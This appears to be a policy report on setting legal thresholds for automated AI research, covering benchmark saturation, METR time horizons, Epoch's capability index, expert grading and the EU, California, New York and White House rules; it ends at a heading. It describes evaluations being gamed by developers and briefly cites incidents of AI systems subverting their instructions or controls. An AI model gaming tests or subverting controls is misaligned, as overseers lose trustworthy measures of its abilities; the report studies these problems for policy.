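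*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that evaluators score a model by taking a weighted average of the differences between its ratings and those of one reference person. All ratings lie between 0 and 1, and a lower score is better. The overall rating normally counts for half. The product of centrality and strength counts for a fifth, and clarity, correctness, irrelevant material and focus on a single issue share the rest. If the model gives an overall rating of 0.7 where the person gave 0.4, and they agree on everything else, the score is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.

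Someone has to rate the critiques only once, and a computer can then score any number of models at almost no cost. Letting models reason before they answer also typically brings no improvement, so the dataset may take longer to saturate than tests of mathematics or coding. But a perfect score requires complete agreement with one person, so a model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. A developer that obtained the ratings could also train a model to imitate that person's taste, which would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

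### Why checkable tasks saturate first

Tasks that are convenient for regulators to use as tests are, for the same reasons, convenient for developers to train on. Companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If a program can check the answer, the company can run this process millions of times. Newsroom America's summary credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

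This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used records of agents at work to test several hypotheses about why they are so much stronger at some tasks than at others. It found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributes mostly to limitations in the data and method. Some hard-to-check tasks may therefore turn out to be easy for AI, so a government shouldn't assume that expert grading alone will keep a test difficult.

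A cheap, reliable AI grader would remove the main cost of open-ended tests, but it would probably also shorten the time they stay useful, because developers could train models against it. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected both bad papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

Other AI graders don't agree closely enough to decide whether a legal duty applies. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the models Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each reviewed the same five AI-written papers twice. Gemini's scores were all 5 or 6 out of 10, averaging 5.4, while Muse Wonder's ranged from 3 to 5 and averaged 4.1. With a threshold of 5, every paper would have passed Gemini's reviews, but most of Muse Wonder's scores would have fallen short. The two models agreed on which qualities were strong and weak, so AI reviews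 may be more useful for describing a paper's faults than for scoring it.

### How often human graders disagree

NeurIPS measured disagreement among human experts in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

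These figures also imply that a paper rejected by one committee had about a one-in-six chance of being accepted by the other. If the committees disagreed on 25% of papers, each accepted about 12.5% that the other rejected. That was half of what each committee accepted, so each accepted about 25% of papers and rejected about 75%. The 12.5% accepted by the other committee is one sixth of that 75%.

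Developers can exploit such odds by submitting many AI-written papers to ordinary blind review. If each paper had a one-in-six chance, a company that submitted 20 would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and it could choose not to disclose the other submissions. At a 2025 workshop, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold. The number of attempts is public in that case, but nothing obliges other developers to disclose theirs.

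More graders would help. The NeurIPS experiments attributed half of the variation in review scores to reviewers' subjective opinions. If those opinions are independent, averaging $k$ reviewers leaves the following share of the variation due to the quality of the papers:

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

The share is 50% for one reviewer, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Most of the benefit comes from the first few reviewers, which helps because experts on a narrow question are scarce and a careful review can take days. But reviewers from the same field may share the same biases, and averaging doesn't remove those.

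### A firm threshold on expert grades

A legislature could replace the 40-task suite with ten shadow evaluations and require a notice if expert panels accept at least three of the ten papers. This rule would be as precise as the original, but the chance of a wrong result would depend on how well the panels judge the papers.

Suppose an agent writes papers that NeurIPS would normally reject, each with a one-in-six chance of acceptance by a new panel. It will reach three acceptances 22% of the time. Requiring five acceptances cuts these false alarms to about 1.5%, but an agent whose papers succeed half the time will then fall short in 38% of tests, compared with 5% when three are required. For a duty as mild as sending a letter, three acceptances seems the better choice. Neither requirement is accurate enough on its own to justify stopping a company's research.

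Ten evaluations on the scale of Kirgis and colleagues' would cost up to $30,000 in model use for each system tested, plus the GPUs. If three experts spent two days on each of the ten papers, grading would take 60 person-days. A government can easily afford that for a few leading models each year. It would find it harder to recruit ten teams willing to hand over their best unpublished questions, particularly if a competitor might run the agent.

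Each set of questions also soon becomes unusable, since the original papers will usually appear within months. The agency would have to collect new questions and could not reuse old ones as anchor tasks. It could instead compare the sets by rerunning an older model on each, provided that the same panel graded the old and new models' papers without knowing which model wrote which.

Six days of agent work and a few weeks of grading are a short delay compared with the time needed to pass a law or hire auditors. The greater difficulty is that the result depends on many discretionary choices, including which questions the agency picks, how it sets up the agent and whom it appoints to the panels. A company facing an expensive duty could challenge any of these choices in court. METR was more cautious with its September tests of Opus 5.5, stating that they were not meant to verify compliance with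 any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the published summary.

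## Putting different tests on one scale

A government that replaces a saturated suite with fresh tasks, longer tasks or expert grading has to set the threshold again. It could avoid this by setting the threshold on a common scale to which scores from new suites can be converted. Two such scales exist. METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work, and a capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

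### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. For most tasks, it pays skilled contractors to finish the work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Next, it runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

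$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the agent has an even chance of success on a task with $t = h$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

METR also reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve reaches 80%. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two. A law that sets a threshold of "eight hours" therefore has to specify the success rate. At 80%, the trigger wouldn't fire until the 50% horizon reached 32 hours, two doublings later than at 50%.

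The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they pass. Human time also explains only part of what makes a task hard for AI. GPT-5, for example, had an estimated horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

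### The ceiling returns as uncertainty

A time horizon has no maximum, but a suite can still lack tasks long enough to measure it. METR can locate the 50% point precisely only if the agent usually passes some tasks and usually fails others. Once an agent passes most of the longest tasks, very different values of $h$ fit the results about equally well.

Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A legal threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, would have fallen inside both this model's interval and that of Claude Mythos Preview (8.5 to 55 hours). An official who saw these intervals would at least have known that the suite was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the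 models, which a pass rate of 97% doesn't show.

Adding long tasks helped only briefly. In early 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the suite, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the top was 5.5 times the estimate.

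### What the longer tasks changed

In November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America. With the new tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. Version 1.1 had given a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, or about sevenfold growth in a year. The two figures are hard to compare because the doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. The version 1.1 data gave only 89 days for models since 2024.

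At 3.6 months per doubling, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress. If METR added longer tasks and raised the limit of reliable measurement from 16 hours to 160, models would reach the new limit in about a year at that rate. METR would probably have to estimate how long humans take on most of the added tasks, since it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1. The scale is therefore least certain for long tasks, where a threshold for research automation would probably be.

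Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

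Cotra suspects that the scale may break down for tasks that take weeks, because people can divide a month-long project more easily than an hour of debugging. A team of agents that could each reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But if it worked even partly, the horizon could jump from 80 hours to 1,000 with little gain in ability. A law that required a notice at 80 hours and an audit at 1,000 might then leave hardly any time between the two. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring such work by the calendar time a large human team would need.

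### Joining benchmarks through shared models

A capability index doesn't need human times. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes how the research organisation combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, even though the models hadn't all taken the same tests. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Leaving aside the points a model could get by guessing, its expected score is

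$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Epoch then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. An index links two benchmarks through models that have scores on both, whereas evaluators equating two versions of one test usually rely on tasks that appear in both versions.

Suppose all slopes are 1 and an old suite, A, has a difficulty of 0. Models X and Y score 73% and 88% on it, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. They then score 27% and 50% on a new suite, B. These scores place X one unit below B's difficulty and Y level with it, so both put the difficulty at 2. A later model, Z, takes only B and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 3. If the law's threshold is 2.5, which corresponds to 92% on A or 62% on B, Z's score on B is enough to show that it has crossed the threshold.

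### When the links are saturated or the weights change

X and Y could link the suites because neither scored close to 0% or 100% on either one. Suppose instead that only one model had taken both suites, passing 39 of A's 40 tasks and scoring 50% on B. Its estimated capability, and therefore B's estimated difficulty, would be 3.7. Both estimates would fall to 2.9 if the model had passed 38 of A's tasks, and neither would be finite if it had passed all 40.

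Every later model tested only on B has this same error, so a single task on an old suite can move all of them by 0.7 units. Running more models on B doesn't fix this, because it shows how far apart those models are but not where they stand relative to a threshold set on A. As with two versions of one test, evaluators need to run the old and new suites on the same models before the old one saturates. Epoch points out that models spend very little time in the middle range of a benchmark, so evaluators have little time to do this.

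The mix of benchmarks also affects a model's position on the scale. Suppose a simpler index averages the capability implied by each benchmark. If a coding test implies a capability of 3.0 and a science test implies 2.0, the model's index is 2.5. Adding a second coding test that also implies 3.0 raises the index to 2.67, so the model crosses a threshold of 2.6 without having improved.

In a fitted index like Epoch's, the effective weights can change even if nobody adds a test. A benchmark is most informative about a model that scores in its middle range. As the coding tests saturate, the remaining hard tests have more influence on the estimates for the best models. If most of those are mathematics tests, the index gradually comes to measure mathematical ability instead of general capability.

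The units are also arbitrary. Leading models gained about 0.6 units a year on the scale in Epoch's paper, while Anthropic's models gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of the index. A threshold such as "150 points" would therefore be meaningless unless the law also fixed the scale, for example by assigning permanent scores to two named models.

### Estimating capability from solved tasks

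If leading models pass every shared task, their scores can't place them on either scale. The log comparisons in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, offer another way to place them. If a judge usually prefers a new model's solutions to those of an older model rated 1, but not to those of another rated 3, the new model's capability is probably around 2.

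This pairwise judging cut the average squared error about fivefold compared with a score-only baseline, but that baseline was easy to beat. Because only solved tasks were used, every score was perfect, so the baseline estimated each new model's capability as the average of the previous half-year's models, as if progress had stopped. A baseline that assumed continued progress at the recent pace would probably have been harder to beat.

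Other ways of using the logs did worse than pairwise judging, which had an average squared error of 0.26. Asking a judge to score one log at a time gave an error of 1.01, and using simple features such as length and writing style gave 0.86.

When the researchers repeated the test on earlier models in mathematics and science, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. Three of the failures were in mathematics, and the worst came in early 2025, when reasoning models arrived. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other models from that half-year. Pairwise judging failed again in mathematics in early 2026, so the arrival of reasoning models can't explain every failure.

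A regulator would also need fuller logs than companies usually provide. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the error on coding from 0.18 to 0.62, and developers of closed models often keep that reasoning private.

The study covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, but none of its benchmarks was a research-engineering suite. It remains unknown whether a judge could tell apart two agents that both pass nearly every run on RE-Bench. The estimates tended to improve when the judge saw more tasks, so RE-Bench is at a disadvantage with only seven environments.

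### Whether outsiders can reproduce the figures

Outsiders can check METR's calculations more easily than its measurements. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and ErnestScribbler has repeated the analysis with different assumptions. But some of the tasks are private, so other organisations can't run the whole suite unless METR shares them. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't promise to test every leading model, and in mid-2026 it still hadn't published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so a trigger based on its published figures could not have fired for either.

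An index like Epoch's takes much less work to reproduce, because Epoch combines existing scores and makes its method public. An agency could recalculate it in an afternoon, but the accuracy of the result would depend on the accuracy of those scores. Anthropic's version of the index is harder to check because it includes models that the company hasn't released.

### When a revision moves past values

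A threshold in hours can stay the same while METR's estimates of old models change. The table shows the 50% horizons of four models in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets, before and after METR introduced version 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
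| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Suppose a law had required companies to notify the government when a model's time horizon passed three hours. Under version 1.0, Opus 4.5 would have been the first model METR measured above that threshold, in November 2025. Under version 1.1, GPT-5 had already passed it in August. The government would have learned in early 2026 that a different company should have given notice months earlier. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, so METR's revision was statistically reasonable, but a company could fairly object to a retroactive duty.

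The revision also made progress look faster, because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, as it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. In March 2026 it revised its estimates again after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

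The human times add further uncertainty. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the latest doubling time. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth from one model to the next is unaffected.

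Time horizons are therefore better suited to tracking the pace of progress than to deciding whether a model has passed a fixed level. Even the measured pace could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, because long tasks would then seem shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

### Whether general capability tracks research automation

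METR's tasks are closer to AI research than those in most benchmarks because they include RE-Bench and other machine-learning work. But METR has found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

Naam found a gap of more than a hundredfold between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google, but his benchmark figures depend on converting Epoch's index into METR horizons. The highest of these figures, 26.7 hours at 80% success, is well above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements became unreliable. Errors in the conversion could explain some of the gap, but probably not a difference that large.

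Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, avoided the conversion by testing six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch set for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result is relevant because Epoch's work is research. It suggests that topping the index doesn't show a model can replace a researcher.

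An index may be more useful for detecting a change in the pace of progress. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But the simulated change happened all at once, and Epoch acknowledges that a real one might be more gradual. If the index usually rises 0.6 units a year, three months at double that pace add only 0.15 extra units. Errors in a few models' scores could hide a difference that small. Even a year after the apparent change at Anthropic, METR's estimates from the company's index still depended heavily on its assumptions.

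Even a real acceleration on an index may not extend to research as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools. However, it had only about a year of data for that test from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. If research judgement does improve more slowly than coding, a threshold on a general index will probably be crossed before AI can automate research. That would be acceptable for a threshold meant to give early notice, but crossing it would be a weak basis for halting development.

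## What current AI laws and commitments require

The three main laws on the most capable AI models, in the European Union, California and New York, don't tie any duty to a measured level of AI research automation. Each defines which models it covers mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. EU law also allows regulators to use capability tests but doesn't name any, while the two states require large developers to write their own thresholds.

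### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

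A compute threshold, unlike the hypothetical 40-task law, doesn't depend on a scaffold, a human baseline or an answer key, and a company can estimate before training whether its model will cross it. Training compute also has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score. But a compute threshold doesn't account for improvements that need no further training. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% because of a new scaffold and corrected grading, with no change in its training compute.

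A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the Commission rejects arguments that the provider can't substantiate, so the burden of proof is on the provider. If a test is saturated and every leading model passes it, the provider can't use it to show that its own model is weak, and the duties remain. Low scores would help the provider's case, so it has a reason to test the model badly.

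### The power to change the EU threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It could therefore add a research-engineering suite, or replace a saturated one, without a new law.

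In the consolidated text of the EU AI Act dated 27 July 2026, the training-compute threshold in Article 51 is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The text names no benchmark and shows no changes to Article 51 from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for an update, but whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the computing used to train leading models also triples, as in Anthropic's example. After two years, a developer could reach the capability that once took 10²⁵ operations with a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability would have to fall to that figure. The Commission says it wants to keep identifying the most advanced models, which would mean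 raising the threshold to 9 × 10²⁵, 81 times the lower figure. A warning about automated research needs the lower figure, because a model doesn't become worse at research when other models overtake it.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same limitation. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it changes as they improve and can't go out of date the way a fixed score can. But it would have applied to the leading models of 2024, which were poor at research, as much as to those of 2026.

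The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, training compute and number of users. The capabilities criterion covers benchmarks, the number of tasks a model can do without extra training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Autonomy is the closest of these to research automation, but the annex doesn't set a level for it. The Commission can also update the criteria by delegated act, so it already has the legal power to add a research-automation test, though it would have to choose the test and justify its choice.

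### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains in more detail how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

Each signatory writes a safety framework and, for each systemic risk, usually defines tiers based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. If a model passes every tier, the signatory has to write a new one, which helps protect against saturation. Signatories also estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which could give regulators some lead time.

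The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and serious efforts to get a model's best performance, but it lets signatories choose the test suites. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk but doesn't require a separate tier for it. A signatory could add one under loss of control and choose the level itself.

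### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

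Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what protections it applies as a result. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Automated AI research isn't on this list, so a developer could probably leave it out of its framework unless it saw it as leading to one of these harms.

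The duties on internal use are more relevant. A developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These disclosures could reveal a good deal about automated research before a product goes on sale. The summaries are due whatever the models score, so saturation can't stop them, although it can leave developers with little to report.

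New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original version applied to models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's thresholds for computing and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its framework duties. The two laws differ mainly in how the states supervise companies.

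| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
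| Review of the law | Yearly recommendations on who and what it covers, first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from 1 January 2028 |

California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

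The department's instructions favour compute thresholds over capability tests. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can check it. A test score fails the first criterion because it doesn't exist until the company has trained the model. It may also fail the third, since outsiders usually can't test an unreleased model. The review also doesn't cover the capability thresholds in companies' frameworks, which are the part of the system that saturation affects.

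New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services has somewhat more freedom, because it can make rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to ask for data on research automation, although a company might argue that this went beyond the law's purpose.

### When a company writes its own threshold

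Both states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes a voluntary threshold enforceable, but the developer can still change it.

Suppose a company writes the 40-task rule into its framework and promises to bring in outside auditors before it uses any model with 36 or more passes internally. Its next model passes 38. If the company skips the audit, it breaks the law. But if it first switches the rule to a harder suite, on which the model passes only 12 of 40 tasks, it doesn't have to bring in auditors. Under both laws, it then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification. It doesn't need a regulator's approval or have to show that 36 passes on the new suite represent the same ability as 36 on the old one.

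The switch might be reasonable, since the old suite could have had as many faults as the original CORE-Bench, and the company's staff would be among the first to know. Legislatures act much more slowly. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the Governor signed it that December and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the bill passed in June had included a threshold of 90% on CORE-Bench Hard or RE-Bench, leading models would have crossed it about a year before the law took effect.

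However, the same procedure lets a company escape a threshold that was working. An outsider would find it hard to tell a repaired test from a weakened one using the published documents. The best evidence would be results for the same models on both suites, which neither law specifically requires. A company can also weaken the consequence without changing the threshold, as Anthropic did when it stopped promising to pause unilaterally. These laws would require a company only to publish and justify such a change to its framework.

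The penalties also give companies a reason to write vague thresholds. A company that promises an audit at 36 passes clearly breaks the law if it skips the audit, but there are few clear ways to break a promise of "appropriate review" for "significantly improved" models. New York's requirement that companies describe their approach "in detail" may help a little. A company could also keep a strict voluntary policy alongside a looser framework written for the state, and probably neither state could enforce the stricter one.

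Thresholds that depend on judgement are hard to enforce even when the wording is precise. If Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate of progress had been part of a binding framework, a state Attorney General would have had trouble proving a violation from METR's figure of 1.97. Both laws also protect statements about risk that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The penalties are also small. California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Bad publicity might deter a company more, and the laws probably help most by putting thresholds and changes to them on record. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could at least look for it later.

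### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies accepted four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the deal leaves room for later federal legislation.

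The original document set no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to some. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

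None of these dated commitments mentions a capability threshold. The minimum standards could still include one, but in early December 2026 it remained unclear whether they would cover research automation. Even if they did, they would be internal standards, so a company might well be able to choose and replace the test itself, as it can under the state laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the arrangement as an instruction to "police yourselves". An auditor could check whether the company had followed its standard, but whether the auditor could also object to a poor test would depend on the terms of the audit.

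The Accord is weaker than the state laws because a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. But it calls for an external auditor, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. If the audits are thorough, they could provide an outside check on the thresholds companies write, which the two state laws lack.

### Proposals to measure research automation

Published proposals address research automation more, but most aim to measure it or disclose the risks rather than attach a legal duty to a particular level of automation. METR's *AI Action Plan comment*, written for the US government, advised officials to prepare for the possibility of requiring stronger security above a capability threshold. It separately recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their research. Another proposal, listed on METR's website, is about keeping the public better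 informed of the risk that developers lose control of their most advanced AI.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that a government can't easily set a trigger without such data, much of which stays inside companies.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting on four subjects:

- how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions
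- incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls
- how companies divide their computing power between activities
- the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, and not to staff

These measures also have weaknesses. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on research staff. Its capital share is 75%. If AI took over half of the staff's work and the company halved its payroll, the share would rise to 86%. But it would rise by the same amount if the company kept all its staff and doubled its spending on computing. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, and recommend using several together.

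A trigger could require two warning signs at once. If each sign gives a false alarm 20% of the time, independently of the other, both will do so only 4% of the time. But requiring both also misses more real cases. If each sign detects 80% of them, again independently, both will detect only 64%. Requiring both might suit an expensive duty such as an audit, while either sign alone could be enough for a notice.

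Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the data as totals for the whole industry, which would protect trade secrets. Totals could show that research was becoming more automated, but not which company had passed a threshold. A government that wanted to place a duty on one developer would need that developer's own figures.

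## How a law can specify a test that will change

A legislature that wants a test result to create a legal duty has to decide how much of the test to write into the law. Leaving more open makes it faster to replace a saturated benchmark, but also makes it easier to argue that an official or a private group is making law without authority.

### Five drafting options

The most rigid option is a statute that names a suite and a score, such as 90% on CORE-Bench Hard. Only the legislature can update it. This raises no question of delegation, because elected representatives made every choice, but it also preserves their mistakes. Under such a statute, a developer could still have insisted on the original answer key after researchers found errors or shortcuts in 31 of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks. Renaming a test can also make the statute ambiguous. NIST, the US standards agency, renamed its Face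 Recognition Vendor Test and split it in two, as NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains. A statute that required a score on the old test would have left developers arguing over which new one counted.

A regulation can instead adopt a published document, such as a testing standard, without reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. In US federal regulations, this covers only the edition that the authorities approved, not later revisions, under section 51.1(f) of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). The agency has to give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, according to the eCFR, the code's online version. To change the incorporation, the agency must publish a notice, under the code's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

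Developers then know which version applies. But the agency must also state where people can examine and obtain copies, which it can't do for a suite of secret tasks. The agency could instead incorporate only the public procedure for writing, running and scoring the tasks.

A law could also refer to a standard "as amended", so that each new version applies on release. Section 51.1(f) rules this out for federal regulations. A statute might still do this, but whoever maintains the test could then change a legal duty without any official's approval. OpenAI maintains MLE-bench and has postponed some repairs until a second version, so a law that referred to MLE-bench "as amended" would let a regulated company change the test that triggers its own duties.

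If the statute describes the capability in words, an agency can choose the tests and replace them. The EU's AI Act allows something similar through Article 51(3), while California's SB 53 leaves the thresholds to each developer. The agency may be able to act within weeks through informal guidance, but a formal regulation can take years. Opponents can object that the legislature has delegated too much. In the United States, a statute that delegates must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, although courts have usually accepted quite general wording. EU law reserves the essential elements of an act for the legislature. A phrase such as "significant AI research ability" invites a challenge on these grounds, whereas "completes half of the projects that take an expert a week" leaves the agency much less to decide.

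The most flexible option is a default rule, under which systems count as having reached the threshold whenever no unsaturated test exists. The rule applies automatically, so nobody has to update it. It also gives developers a reason to pay for a harder test, because that is how they can avoid the duties that the threshold triggers. The objection is that the rule imposes these duties without evidence that a system is dangerous. A legislature can answer much of this objection by applying the rule only to systems that have reached the top of the last usable test, and by letting developers prove that their systems are less capable.

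### Lawmaking takes longer than a suite lasts

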